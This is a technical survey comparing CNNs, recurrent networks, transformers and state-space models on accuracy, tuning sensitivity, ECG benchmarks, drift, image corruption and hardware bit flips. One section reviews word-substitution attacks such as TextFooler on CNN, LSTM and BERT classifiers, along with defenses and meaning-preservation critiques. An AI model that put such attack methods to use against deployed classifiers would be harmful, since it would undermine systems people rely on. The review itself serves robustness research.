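The widest gap in the table is on copy memory. The network reads ten random digits from 1 to 8, then a long run of zeros, and must then repeat the ten digits. In a separate experiment, Bai and colleagues varied the number of zeros and measured accuracy on the ten digits. Guessing gives 12.5 percent. The TCN scored 100 percent at every length. The LSTM fell below 20 percent before the run reached 50 steps, and the GRU before it reached 200. All three networks had about 10,000 weights.

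Vanishing gradients are a likely reason the recurrent networks failed, but recurrence doesn't make the task impossible. The EURNN, a recurrent network with specially constrained weights, did well at 500 steps, although the TCN clearly beat it at 1,000. The TCN itself did no better than guessing when the researchers shortened its filters to three steps or fewer. The TCN's designers had the advantage of knowing how far back the digits were, so they could choose a long enough window. In many real applications, nobody knows in advance how much of the past matters.

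A later test, selective copying, scatters the items to remember among irrelevant ones. Feng, Tung and colleagues (2024) used it in *Were RNNs All We Needed?* to test minimal versions of the LSTM and the GRU. The gates in these versions depend on the current input but not on the previous hidden state, so a computer can process all steps of a training sequence at once. The minimal GRU scored 99.5 percent and the minimal LSTM 96.0 percent. Mamba, whose update also depends on the input, scored 99.8 percent.

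Models based on fixed convolutions did much worse. S4, an older state-space model equivalent to one very long filter, scored between 18 and 57 percent depending on the network around it. Hyena, which also uses long convolutions, scored about 30 percent. Feng and colleagues took the scores for S4, Hyena and Mamba from the paper that introduced Mamba, so the models were not all trained under the same conditions. But the gap is large and easy to explain. A filter can copy across a fixed delay by picking up whatever arrived a known number of steps earlier, but selective copying requires the network to keep or discard each item based on its content, as gates do.

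Depth also mattered. The minimal GRU averaged only 37 percent with one layer, because its gates could not take earlier inputs into account, but reached 96.8 percent with two.

The differences between designs almost disappeared on ordinary text. When trained to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works, the minimal GRU had a loss of 1.548, the minimal LSTM 1.555, Mamba 1.575 and a transformer 1.547. This was a small experiment on graphics processors with 16 gigabytes of memory, so it provides little evidence of how the same designs would compare in a large language model.

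### Classifying text

In the language tests above, a network has to continue a text. Yin, Kann and colleagues (2017), in *Comparative Study of CNN and RNN for Natural Language Processing*, mostly tested networks on classifying or matching texts. They compared a CNN, a GRU and an LSTM on seven tasks, trained every network from scratch and searched for the best settings separately for each network and task.

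The GRU beat the CNN on four tasks: judging whether a film review is positive (86.3 percent against 82.4), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (78.8 against 77.1), answering questions that require following a chain of facts in a database (55.7 against 54.4), and naming the relation between two things in a sentence (68.6 against 68.0). The CNN did better at picking the sentence that answers a question (63.7 against 62.6), matching a question to a type of fact in a database (71.5 against 69.8), and labeling each word's part of speech (94.2 against 93.2). Its lead in labeling disappeared when the recurrent networks read each sentence in both directions, which let them use the words on both sides, as the CNN does.

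On film reviews, the GRU and the CNN did about equally well on sentences of fewer than ten words, and the GRU's advantage grew with length. The CNN misclassified one sentence recommending a film that viewers "won't want to miss". Both "won't" and "miss" usually appear in negative reviews, so the praise is clear only from the whole phrase. When a single key phrase settles the answer, however, the GRU may overlook it in a long sentence. The CNN in this study was very simple, with one convolutional layer and filters of three or five words. A deeper CNN would combine information from more words, so these results don't show that CNNs in general can't handle long sentences.

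The scores changed gradually with the learning rate but swung widely with the size of the hidden layer or the number of examples per update. Despite these swings, the CNN scored mostly below the recurrent networks on film reviews and mostly above them on picking answers, the two tasks that Yin and colleagues plotted. Still, a researcher who tuned one network carefully and left the other at arbitrary settings could easily have obtained a different ranking.

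### How much of a gap comes from tuning

Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, showed that unequal tuning had produced a wrong ranking in published research. Newer recurrent designs, including the recurrent highway network, had outperformed the LSTM in published results on the Penn Treebank. The best published highway network had a perplexity of 65.4, and an LSTM of similar size had 69.0. Melis and colleagues tuned both designs with the same automatic search, which took about 1,500 trials for a typical model. The LSTM's perplexity fell to 58.3 and the highway network's to 62.2, which reversed the ranking. They suspect that the inventors of the highway network had already tuned it more thoroughly than anyone had tuned the LSTM.

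Tuning has a large effect compared with the differences between families. In the 2018 comparison, the LSTM's perplexity was about 10 points lower than the TCN's on the same text. A tuned LSTM from Melis and colleagues had a perplexity of 59.6, 19 points lower than the LSTM in that comparison, with 10 million weights instead of 13 million. Part of the improvement came from changes to the network and its training, such as a different way of randomly switching off connections. Settings also don't transfer well between datasets. An LSTM with settings tuned for the Penn Treebank had a perplexity of 83.2 on a second collection of text, and retuning lowered it to 69.1.

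Chance affects results much less on these datasets. When Melis and colleagues retrained their best models from different random starts, the perplexity typically varied by about 0.4. They concluded that a gap of 1.0 between models trained this way is reliable. The 10-point gap between the LSTM and the TCN is therefore almost certainly not due to chance alone, but tuning could explain it.

This objection applies to both families. Bai and colleagues pointed out that researchers had spent years refining LSTMs and had made no such effort for the TCN. More tuning might have let the recurrent networks catch up in the nine tests they lost, or widened the TCN's lead. Melis and colleagues' study can't settle this, because all its networks were recurrent.

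A still larger experiment, by Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015) in *LSTM*, compared the standard LSTM with eight slightly modified variants on speech, handwriting and music. It tested 200 random combinations of settings for each version and task. The 5,400 training runs took about 15 years of computing time. None of the variants was significantly better than the standard LSTM. For the standard LSTM, the learning rate accounted for more than two thirds of the variation in test performance on every task.

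That share depends on the range of settings searched, which here covered learning rates from one in a million to one in a hundred. Greff and colleagues found that performance changed little across a wide band of good learning rates, so a competent engineer would avoid most of the bad results. Tuning can hide or reverse modest differences between reasonable designs, but it can't make up for the lack of an essential part. For example, removing the forget gate made the LSTM significantly worse on all three tasks, even after the researchers retuned the settings.

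### Heart recordings from 2020 to 2026

The 2018 ranking has not held up as a general rule. Electrocardiograms (ECGs) are a good test of it, because researchers have compared architectures for years on the same public dataset, PTB-XL. It contains about 21,800 ten-second recordings, and its recommended split keeps all of a patient's recordings in the same subset. Most studies report the AUROC, which is the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random recording with a condition than to a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect network scores 1.

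*Deep Learning for ECG Analysis* (Strodthoff, Wagner and colleagues, 2020), the first benchmark on the PTB-XL data, found that recurrent networks scored slightly lower than CNNs. For five broad groups of diagnoses, the best CNN scored 0.930 and an LSTM 0.927, each with a margin of error of 0.005 or 0.006. The gap was larger for labels that describe the shape of the waveform (0.899 against 0.851). *ECG-Lens* (2026) also ranked a deep CNN above an LSTM on PTB-XL, but it ranked the deep CNN above a simpler CNN as well.

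Newer recurrent designs have not changed these results much. Mert, Akdoğan and Üvet (2026), in *Multi-Label 12-Lead ECG Classification on the PTB-XL Dataset*, trained several networks on the recommended split for the same five groups. A CNN scored 0.922, a Mamba variant that reads the recording in both directions scored 0.923, and xLSTM, a modernized LSTM, scored 0.910. The plain LSTM of 2020 had scored higher than xLSTM, which suggests that differences in how two teams train their networks can affect scores more than six years of new designs.

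Mert and colleagues also report how often each network got all five labels right, which a clinic would care about more than AUROC. The CNN made at least one mistake on 42.7 percent of the recordings, Mamba on 41.7 percent and xLSTM on 42.6 percent. So xLSTM, which had the lowest AUROC of the three, had almost the same error rate as the CNN. With roughly 2,100 test recordings and one training run per network, none of these differences is distinguishable from chance.

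In *Benchmarking ECG FMs*, Al-Masud, Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff (2025) found a clearer difference across 26 tasks from 12 datasets. Among networks trained from scratch, S4 did much better than a CNN with 15 times as many weights. The CNN typically ranked four or more places lower when only statistically significant differences were counted. A small state-space model that the team pretrained on 10.7 million recordings led in five of seven task categories. The team concluded that architecture matters more than size.

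The result doesn't favor either family, because state-space models like S4 belong to both. The comparison is also limited because it used the same learning rate for all models, which may have suited some better than others, and included only one CNN trained from scratch. In adult ECG interpretation, the most studied category, the three best models were a CNN, a transformer and a state-space model, all pretrained on other recordings.

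Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, object that such benchmarks change the architecture and the training method at the same time, and so can't separate their effects. They trained more than 120 CNNs and transformers of different sizes. Some models of each architecture learned from diagnoses, and others from unlabeled recordings. The CNNs generally had the lowest loss on other ECG datasets, but among the largest models, transformers trained on unlabeled recordings overtook them. This study doesn't fully separate the two effects either, because the CNNs and transformers learned from the unlabeled recordings by different methods.

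Li and colleagues also compared existing models on six ECG benchmarks. Seven CNNs trained from scratch had average AUROCs from 0.699 to 0.812, and seven transformers from 0.712 to 0.784. The CNNs therefore differed more from one another than the two families typically did. One CNN, an earlier design also called a TCN, scored 0.767, while the three best scored between 0.796 and 0.812. Those three used settings from the 2020 ECG benchmark, and the others used settings recommended for general time series, so the ranking may partly reflect tuning. Pretraining on large collections of ECGs helped both families, raising the best CNN score to 0.866 and the best transformer score to 0.882. The comparison included no LSTMs or GRUs.

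### How many test inputs a comparison needs

A small test set can make two equally good networks look different. Bando and Tanaka (2021), in *Attempt to Predict Failure Case Classification in a Failure Database*, trained networks to sort written reports of failures in Japanese communication and financial systems. On 200 test reports, a CNN assigned 89.8 percent to the correct detailed category and an RNN 84.4 percent. If we treat the two results as independent samples, the 95 percent margin of error for the difference is

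1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies and n is the number of test reports for each network. This gives about 6.5 percentage points, which is more than the observed gap of 5.4. The scores are averages over five runs, but averaging doesn't reduce this margin, because every run used the same 200 reports.

Both networks classified the same reports, so a more sensitive test would use only the reports on which they disagreed. The CNN got about 11 more reports right than the RNN. If the CNN alone was right on 15 reports and the RNN alone on 4, two equally good networks would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2 percent of the time. With 25 and 14, they would do so about 11 percent of the time, which would be weak evidence that the CNN is better. Bando and Tanaka give only the totals for each network, so readers can't tell how the disagreements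 were split.

A plain layered network was the most accurate in the study, at 92.4 percent, ahead of the convolutional and recurrent networks. It received word counts, while the other two received lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each word. Bando and Tanaka attribute the differences in accuracy mainly to these inputs. With broader categories, the gaps shrank and the convolutional network came first at 97.4 percent, followed by the plain network at 96.9 and the recurrent network at 95.3.

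Yin and colleagues tested both networks on 1,821 sentences from film reviews. With a test set this large, the margin of error is about 2.4 points, so the GRU's 3.9-point lead over the CNN is unlikely to be due to the choice of sentences.

Engineers can also calculate in advance how many test inputs they need. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between failure rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5 percent significance level, each network needs about

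n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent test inputs. Telling a failure rate of 2 percent from one of 3 percent takes roughly 3,800 inputs per network. Testing both networks on the same inputs can reduce this number if they tend to fail together.

The required sample size grows quickly as failures become rarer. The airport sign detector described earlier may miss at most 2 signs in 10,000. Distinguishing that rate from 3 in 10,000 takes about 390,000 independent signs per network. Researchers would also have to retrain each network several times with comparable tuning to attribute the difference to the architectures.

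## Tests on data that changes over time or is deliberately altered

The comparisons so far tested networks on the same kind of data they were trained on. Robustness also matters, because inputs and even the correct answers can change over time, and attackers may alter inputs on purpose.

### Measuring how quickly a network goes out of date

Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, compared how different architectures lose accuracy as time passes. They divided each of three dated collections into periods, trained a network on everything up to a cutoff, and tested it on the periods before and after. They repeated this for every possible cutoff. If Mᵢⱼ is the score of a network trained up to period i and tested on period j, then

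decay = (average of all Mᵢᵢ) − (average of all Mᵢⱼ with j later than i).

The first average measures how well the networks did on held-out examples from the most recent period in their training data. The second measures how well they did on periods after the cutoff. For error scores, where lower is better, the subtraction is reversed so that a higher decay is always worse.

A network can have low decay because it performs well on new data or because it performed poorly from the start. An engineer choosing a network therefore needs to know its score on data from future periods as well as its decay.

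### A century of yearbook portraits

The first collection contains 37,921 portraits of American high school seniors from 1905 to 2013. The task is to tell male students from female ones even as hairstyles, clothing and image quality change over the decades. Holzinger and Colletti trained four families of networks in three sizes each, with five random starts. The residual networks in the table are CNNs with extra connections that skip layers, and the plain networks have no built-in information about which pixels are neighbors.

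| Network | Accuracy on later years, % | Decay, points |
|---|---|---|
| CNN, small | 74.7 | 12.3 |
| CNN, medium | 78.4 | 13.9 |
| CNN, large | 79.0 | 13.7 |
| Residual network, small | 75.0 | 12.3 |
| Residual network, medium | 75.8 | 13.1 |
| Residual network, large | 76.1 | 13.9 |
| Plain network, small | 62.3 | 7.1 |
| Plain network, medium | 73.0 | 12.7 |
| Plain network, large | 72.7 | 12.2 |
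| Vision transformer, small | 64.6 | 9.6 |
| Vision transformer, medium | 66.1 | 10.1 |
| Vision transformer, large | 60.3 | 8.0 |

The best CNNs started near 92.8 percent and lost about 13.8 points, while the small plain network started at 69.3 percent and lost only 7.1. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that a strong inductive bias makes a network learn precise cues that quickly go out of date. As evidence, they mapped the pixels that most influenced the output. When they extended the training data from 1950 to 1970, the CNN's most influential pixels narrowed from the cheeks and mouth to two spots at the eyes. The plain network's influential pixels were spread over the whole picture, including the background.

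The table gives some reason to doubt this explanation. The medium and large plain networks have no built-in preference for local patterns, yet they lost about as much accuracy as the small CNN. Starting accuracy may matter more, because a network that starts higher has more to lose. Guessing gets 50 percent of the portraits right. The large CNN started roughly 43 points above that and lost 13.7 of them, or 32 percent of its advantage, so it was steadier by this measure than the small plain network, which lost 37 percent. Comparing error rates favors the plain network again, since the CNN's almost tripled, from about 7 to 21 percent, while the plain network's rose from about 31 to 38 percent.

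Despite their faster decay, the six CNNs trained on the portraits were the most accurate networks on portraits from later years, ahead of even nine networks that other teams had pretrained on large image collections. Those nine decayed by only 7.9 to 10.4 points but scored between 57.9 and 70.6 percent on later years. The CNNs' lead shrank as the gap in time grew, and on the most distant years every network's accuracy was close to chance.

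The averages also depend heavily on the earliest cutoffs. With 104 yearly periods, a network trained only on the first is tested on the 103 that follow, and each later cutoff leaves fewer periods to test on. About half of the future tests therefore come from the first 30 cutoffs, when the networks had few portraits to learn from. Networks trained only on 1905 portraits scored between 44.7 and 50.7 percent on later years, no better than guessing.

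Other cutoffs give different rankings. When trained up to 1944, the vision transformers lost 20.3 points on average and the CNNs lost 16.7. When trained up to 1978, every family did better on later years than on 1978, and the CNNs improved by 5.3 points. The 1978 portraits seem to have been unusually hard, so the measure of decay reflects differences between years as well as the aging of the network.

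### Product reviews and scientific papers

The portrait test included no recurrent networks, but the two text tests did. In one, a network reads an Amazon product review and predicts its rating from one to five stars. Holzinger and Colletti used 300,000 reviews from 2014 to 2023, divided into half-year periods. They averaged the squared error within each star rating and then across the ratings, so that the very common five-star reviews would not dominate.

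All the networks in the table below received the same input. RoBERTa, a transformer pretrained on general text, turned each word into a list of numbers, and its weights stayed fixed, so the networks differ only in how they combine the words. The recurrent networks read each review in both directions, and the large LSTM also has an attention layer.

| Network | Trained weights | Error on later reviews | Decay |
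|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, small | 88,000 | 0.860 | 0.114 |
| CNN, medium | 461,000 | 0.885 | 0.093 |
| CNN, large | 1.9 million | 0.871 | 0.078 |
| GRU, small | 99,000 | 0.797 | 0.116 |
| LSTM, medium | 536,000 | 0.824 | 0.128 |
| LSTM, large | 2.2 million | 0.819 | 0.106 |

The recurrent networks had lower initial errors than the CNNs, about 0.68 to 0.71 against 0.75 to 0.79. Their performance also declined faster, although the two small networks declined at almost the same rate. On later reviews, all three recurrent networks still had lower errors than any of the CNNs. The CNNs did worst of the four trained families on these reviews, behind plain networks that ignored word order, which had errors of 0.834 to 0.848. Transformers trained on the same input did about as well as the recurrent networks, with errors of 0.776 to 0.829, and their performance declined a little less.

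Which family does better depends on the training cutoff here too. When training stopped in the first half of 2014, the CNNs' average error on later reviews was 1.002 and the recurrent networks' was 1.101. With a cutoff in early 2017, the recurrent networks had the lower error, 0.794 against the CNNs' 0.859, and by early 2023 they had also decayed less. The networks with the earliest cutoff had only half a year of reviews to learn from and the longest period to predict. Either could explain why the CNNs did better with that cutoff.

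In the other text test, networks classify scientific papers from 2000 to 2025 into seven subjects by title and abstract. As with the heart recordings, the score is the AUROC, here averaged over the subjects and given as a percentage. On later papers, the CNNs lost 2.7 to 3.4 points and the recurrent networks lost 2.9 to 3.2, and both scored about 95 percent. Holzinger and Colletti suggest that RoBERTa's numbers already contain a paper's topic, so the architecture can add little.

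A model that decays slowly on one task may not do so on another. DeBERTa-v3, a pretrained transformer with only a final layer trained on each task, had the lowest decay on product reviews but the second highest on scientific papers, at 6.5 points.

The researchers did not match the families in size, and on the portraits the smaller CNNs decayed less than the larger ones, so the effects of design and size are hard to separate. RoBERTa was published in 2019, so a network "trained up to 2014" started from word representations learned partly from later text. The text results average three random starts, and the study has no significance tests, so a difference in decay of 0.114 against 0.116 is not evidence that the designs differ. The gap in error on later reviews is more convincing because it held at all three sizes.

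### Images altered by degrees

Another way to test robustness is to alter test images and increase the change step by step. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, did this for more than 40 image classifiers. They used an image generator to produce pictures of 100 kinds of object and then applied 14 changes, such as heavy snow, fog, or a cartoon style, at five levels of severity. For each kind of change, they calculated

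relative error = Σₛ (Eₛ − E₀) / Σₛ (Aₛ − A₀),

where Eₛ is the network's error rate at severity s and E₀ is its error rate on the unchanged images. Aₛ and A₀ are the same quantities for AlexNet, a CNN from 2012 that serves as the yardstick. A score of 0.5 means that the network's error rate rose half as much as AlexNet's. The table shows averages over all the changes for five networks of similar size that learned from the same images.

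| Network | Type | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | CNN | 0.790 |
| ConvNeXt | newer CNN | 0.686 |
| ViT | transformer | 0.926 |
| DeiT3 | transformer with a newer training recipe | 0.610 |
| VMamba | state-space model | 0.574 |

Whether transformers or CNNs are more robust depends on the training recipe. ViT was less robust than both CNNs, but DeiT3, which has nearly the same design, was more robust than both. Robustness also varied with the pretraining method. Four copies of the same transformer, pretrained on the same images by different methods, had relative errors from 0.636 to 0.926, a wider range than the gap between the two CNNs.

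Dünkel and colleagues conclude that state-space models are more robust than transformers and CNNs. The evidence is thin, because they tested only one state-space model, VMamba, and its lead over DeiT3 was small. A larger version of DeiT3 matched VMamba's score exactly. They also tested no LSTMs or GRUs, so the comparison doesn't show how these older recurrent designs would perform.

The ranking also changed with the severity of the alteration. When the researchers made images look increasingly like paintings, ViT lost the least accuracy at a low severity but did worse than the others at high ones. Networks failed gradually as snow got heavier, whereas most failures in the cartoon style appeared suddenly at about the same severity. A single average would hide these differences, and an engineer who expects light snow may need a different network from one who expects a blizzard.

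The score measures how much a network's error rate rises, not how often it fails. ConvNeXt was less robust than DeiT3 but more accurate on unchanged images. The image generator may also change other things along with the weather, so snow may not be the cause of every failure in the snow test. Human viewers found that about 1 percent of the generated images no longer showed the right object.

### Attacks that replace words

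Attackers, unlike snow and fog, target a particular network's weaknesses. In a word-level attack on a text classifier, a program replaces some words with similar ones until the classifier's answer changes, while automatic checks are supposed to keep the meaning the same. The program searches for changes separately for each network, so the result is closer to that network's worst-case performance than to its typical performance.

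Researchers usually report accuracy before and after the attack. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts that the attack manages to turn into errors:

attack success rate = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before.

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, tested an attack called TextFooler on a CNN, an LSTM and BERT, a large transformer that Google had pretrained on general text. They used 1,000 texts from each of five collections of reviews and news. The attack reduced accuracy to 0–15.9 percent for the CNN, 0.3–16.4 percent for the LSTM and 6.6–19.3 percent for BERT. Under attack, the LSTM was more accurate than the CNN on all five collections, by at most 2.3 points. On single sentences from film reviews, the attack succeeded on 96 percent of those the CNN had classified correctly, and the share was the same for the LSTM.

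Three later studies used the same attack on the same kinds of network. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) used it as a baseline for a new attack. *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?* (Chen and Ji, 2022) and *Less is More* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used it to test defenses. The table shows accuracy before and after TextFooler for networks with ordinary training.

| Texts | Study | CNN, % | LSTM, % | BERT, % |
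|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | Jin and colleagues | 89.2 → 0.0 | 89.8 → 0.3 | 90.9 → 13.6 |
| IMDB film reviews | Garg and Ramakrishnan | 81.0 → 31.0 | 82.0 → 20.0 | 85.0 → 32.0 |
| IMDB film reviews | Chen and Ji | 88.6 → 3.7 | 88.0 → 0.2 | 91.7 → 3.8 |
| IMDB film reviews | Lu and colleagues | 88.7 → 5.8 | 87.4 → 8.2 | 94.1 → 36.2 |
| AG News topics | Jin and colleagues | 91.5 → 1.5 | 91.3 → 3.8 | 94.2 → 12.5 |
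| AG News topics | Chen and Ji | 91.3 → 8.7 | 91.1 → 45.0 | 93.6 → 11.8 |
| AG News topics | Lu and colleagues | 92.0 → 54.5 | 92.8 → 59.2 | 94.7 → 70.1 |

The gap between the CNN and the LSTM varies in size and direction. On IMDB, the LSTM kept more accuracy in two studies and the CNN in the other two. On AG News, the LSTM was ahead in all three studies, but its lead ranged from 2 to 36 points. Garg and Ramakrishnan used seven collections. Under TextFooler, the CNN kept more accuracy on six of them, though by less than half a point on two. Under the strongest version of their own attack, the CNN was ahead on four and the LSTM on two, with one tie.

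The same architecture's accuracy often varied widely between studies. After the attack, the CNN's accuracy ranged from 0 to 31 percent on IMDB reviews and from 1.5 to 54.5 percent on AG News texts. Details such as how closely a replacement has to match the original word seem to matter more than the choice between a CNN and an LSTM. The size of the test set may also affect the results. Garg and Ramakrishnan's IMDB scores are all whole percentages, which suggests that they tested only about 100 reviews. If so, the margin of error for the 11-point difference between 31 and 20 percent would be about 12 points.

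Zhu, Zhao and Wu (*BeamAttack*, 2023) ran six attacks on networks that classify film reviews. For every attack and dataset, the success rates against the CNN and the LSTM were within one percentage point of each other. Their own attack succeeded on 99.9 percent of short reviews against both the CNN and the LSTM, and on 97.9 percent against BERT. Success rates this close to 100 percent leave little room for a difference between architectures to show.

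BERT usually kept more accuracy than the CNN and LSTM. However, it kept less than the LSTM on AG News in Chen and Ji's study. In BeamAttack, one of the six attacks worked better on BERT than on the other two when all three classified short reviews. BERT is also far larger and was pretrained on a huge amount of other text, so its advantage doesn't show that attention makes a network harder to fool.

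An attack that succeeds on one network may fail on another. In Jin and colleagues' tests, the CNN correctly classified 74.9 percent of the altered IMDB reviews that the LSTM had misclassified, so combining networks is a possible defense.

The effect of attacks on a classifier's failure rate in use depends on how common they are. If an attacker alters one text in 1,000, even an attack that always succeeds adds no more than 0.1 percentage points to the failure rate. The share of altered texts could be much higher for a spam filter, because many senders try to get past it.

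### Training matters more than the choice of network

The usual defense against such attacks is adversarial training, in which the network also learns from altered texts labeled with the correct answers. Lu and colleagues applied one version of it to all three networks. On IMDB reviews altered by TextFooler, the CNN's accuracy rose from 5.8 to 71.6 percent, the LSTM's from 8.2 to 73.5 and BERT's from 36.2 to 65.0. The LSTM led the CNN by only about 2 points both before and after the training, while BERT went from the most accurate of the three to the least. The training also lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews, by 4.9 points for the CNN, 3.9 for the LSTM and 1.2 for BERT.

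Lu and colleagues also found that in about 90 percent of cases, the altered text contained words or word pairs that were rarer in the training data than those in the original. They then trained the networks on texts with rarer word pairs, without searching for the most damaging changes. The networks resisted attacks about as well as after ordinary adversarial training, and their accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews fell by only about one point. Part of the weakness therefore seems to come from gaps in the training data that all three architectures share.

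The choice of defense can determine whether the CNN or the LSTM is more accurate under attack. Chen and Ji developed a form of adversarial training that also pushes the network to treat a word and its replacement as equally important. They tested it against TextFooler and an older attack called PWWS. Under PWWS, the LSTM classified 54.5 percent of AG News texts correctly after ordinary training, and the CNN 18.9 percent. After standard adversarial training, the LSTM got 61.2 percent right and the CNN 33.2 percent. After Chen and Ji's training, the CNN got 71.4 percent right and the LSTM 62.4 percent.

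Protection against one attack may not extend to others. Using sentences from film reviews, Chen and Ji tested networks that had gone through standard adversarial training against TextFooler on six attacks not used in that training. The CNN did worse than an undefended CNN on four attacks and better on only one, while the LSTM improved on four. With the new training method, both networks improved on all six attacks, and the CNN kept more accuracy than the LSTM under each.

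### Whether the altered texts keep their meaning

These results count as failures only if the altered text still has the same correct answer. If an attack replaces "good" with "bad", a classifier is right to change its answer. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, argue that most attacks do not meet this condition. They studied four attacks on BERT, including TextFooler, PWWS and BAE, and estimated that 96 to 99 percent of successful attempts did not preserve the text's meaning.

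Their estimate has two steps. First, they paid people to rate individual word replacements on a scale from 1 to 7, where 5 means "somewhat agree" that the meaning stays the same. For each attack, people rated 100 replacements without context and another 100 with the surrounding words. With context, 24 percent of TextFooler's replacements scored above 5, compared with 13 percent for PWWS, 7 percent for a third attack and 3 percent for BAE.

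The second step takes into account that most attacks replace several words. Hauser and colleagues treated an attack as valid only if every replacement in it was valid. If q is the share of valid replacements and p(i) is the share of attacks that change i words, then the share of valid attacks is

V = Σᵢ p(i) qⁱ.

If each word change has a 24 percent chance of being valid, an attack that changes three words has only a 1.4 percent chance. Averaging over the number of words the attacks actually changed gives an estimate that about 4 percent of TextFooler's successful attacks and about 1 percent of BAE's were valid.

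The formula assumes that the replacements in a text are independent. Hauser and colleagues argue that their estimate of the share of valid attacks is, if anything, too high, because people are less likely to accept a sentence with several changes than each change on its own. But the estimate could also be too low. If 48 percent of replacements were valid in half of all texts and none were valid in the other half, the overall share of valid replacements would still be 24 percent, but 5.5 percent of three-word attacks would be valid instead of 1.4 percent. Most attacks would still fail the test.

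The attacks' inventors had got much more favorable results by asking people different questions. Jin and colleagues showed people whole sentences, and they gave 92 percent of the altered film review sentences the same label as the originals. Hauser and colleagues highlighted the changed words because, they object, people comparing two long texts may overlook a few changes.

Whether an altered text is a fair test depends on what the classifier has to do. If it only has to recognize whether a review is positive, the altered review can read badly as long as it is still clearly positive. In Garg and Ramakrishnan's study of three collections of reviews, people identified the sentiment of 90 to 96 percent of the original texts and 79 to 85 percent of the altered ones, all of which had fooled BERT. Most of the altered texts therefore exposed real failures to recognize sentiment, even if their exact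 meaning had changed. The standard is stricter for a classifier that checks facts, because changing one word can make a true statement false.

Later work mostly supports the objection. *TaeBench* (2024) summarizes three earlier studies that found many of the replacements ungrammatical or wrong in meaning. In a 2024 contest, teams had to fool classifiers without changing a message's meaning. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) reports that human judges accepted only 11 percent of one team's altered texts as keeping their meaning. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports that the judges found 7 percent of another team's texts kept their meaning, 63 percent changed it and 30 percent made no sense. Almost all of that team's texts targeted a classifier that had gone through adversarial training, so fooling it may have taken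 heavier changes than usual.

Researchers still use these attacks as standard tests despite this objection. *RTD-Guard* (2026), which proposes a way to detect altered texts, uses TextFooler, PWWS and BAE. It describes word-level attacks as striking the best balance between success, stealth and preserving meaning.

Hauser and colleagues tested only BERT, so their percentages may not hold for CNNs and LSTMs. On all five collections in Jin and colleagues' experiments, TextFooler had to replace a larger share of the words to fool BERT than to fool the CNN or the LSTM. Each extra replacement is another chance to change the text's meaning. If researchers counted only the attacks that preserve meaning, accuracy after an attack would rise for all three networks, and probably most for BERT. None of these studies measured how that would change the gap between the CNN and the LSTM.

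## Experiments with hardware faults

The comparisons so far assume that the computer running the network works correctly. But chips occasionally flip a bit because a particle strikes them, the supply voltage fluctuates or a memory cell is weak. Hardware engineers usually measure the rate of resulting failures in FIT, or failures per billion hours. In most of their experiments, a failure means that the output differs from what the same network produces on fault-free hardware, so mistakes the network also makes without a fault do not count.

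### How a flipped bit becomes a wrong answer

Networks often store each number in 32 bits: one for the sign, eight for an exponent e, and 23 for the digits of m, a number from 1 up to 2. The stored value is ±m × 2ᵉ⁻¹²⁷. Flipping a digit bit changes the value slightly, but flipping an exponent bit multiplies or divides it by a power of two. In an example from *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), flipping the top exponent bit turned 0.2 into about 6.8 × 10³⁷. Flipping the last digit bit would have changed 0.2 by about 0.000000015. Trained weights are usually smaller than 2, so their top exponent bit is 0 and flipping it makes them enormous.

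Fixed-point formats give each bit a constant place value, which limits the damage. If the format covers values from −R to R, the top bit is worth R, the next R/2, and so on. When each bit flips with a small probability p, the expected squared change in a weight is about

p (R² + R²/4 + R²/16 + …) = 4pR²/3.

This follows from a theorem about integers that Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026) proved in *From Arithmetic to Logic*. Halving the range therefore cuts the squared error to a quarter, while adding low-order bits barely changes it.

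The damaged number then becomes part of a sum, which the layer passes through a fixed curve. Many CNNs use a curve called ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so a huge positive error passes straight through. LSTMs and GRUs use curves that flatten out, so even a corrupted gate stays between 0 and 1. Bacellar and colleagues rank such bounded curves as more resilient than ReLU. That could favor gated recurrent networks, but they also carry a corrupted hidden state from one step to the next, so the theory doesn't show which family tolerates faults better.

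A hardware fault may have no effect, crash the program, or cause it to finish normally with a wrong output. Engineers call the last outcome silent data corruption. It is the most dangerous of the three when nobody checks the output, because a crash alerts the rest of the system.

### From upsets to failures per hour

The failure rate from flipped bits is a product of three factors:

failures per hour = N × u × c.

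N is the number of unprotected bits, u is the number of upsets per bit per hour, and c is the chance that an upset changes the output in a way that matters. Suppose a network has 25 million 8-bit weights, or 200 million bits. If every million bits suffer 100 upsets per billion hours and one upset in 500 changes an answer, the failure rate is 200 × 100 / 500 = 40 FIT, or one failure in 25 million hours. (The upset rate is made up for illustration.)

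The upset rate depends on the chip and its surroundings, and is much higher in orbit than at sea level. The architecture can affect only N and c. Experiments that flip one bit per run measure c alone. Other experiments flip each bit with the same probability, called the bit error rate, so larger networks have more flips and the result depends on both N and c.

The two kinds of experiment can rank networks in opposite orders. If network A has 100 times as many bits as network B, but each flip is a tenth as likely to cause a failure, A will do better in a single-flip test but fail ten times as often in use.

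### Simulated faults and neutron beams

Most researchers simulate faults in software. They run the network normally, run it again with a flipped bit and compare the outputs. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) imitates memory faults by changing a weight before the network uses it, and faults in the arithmetic circuits by changing a result immediately after the calculation.

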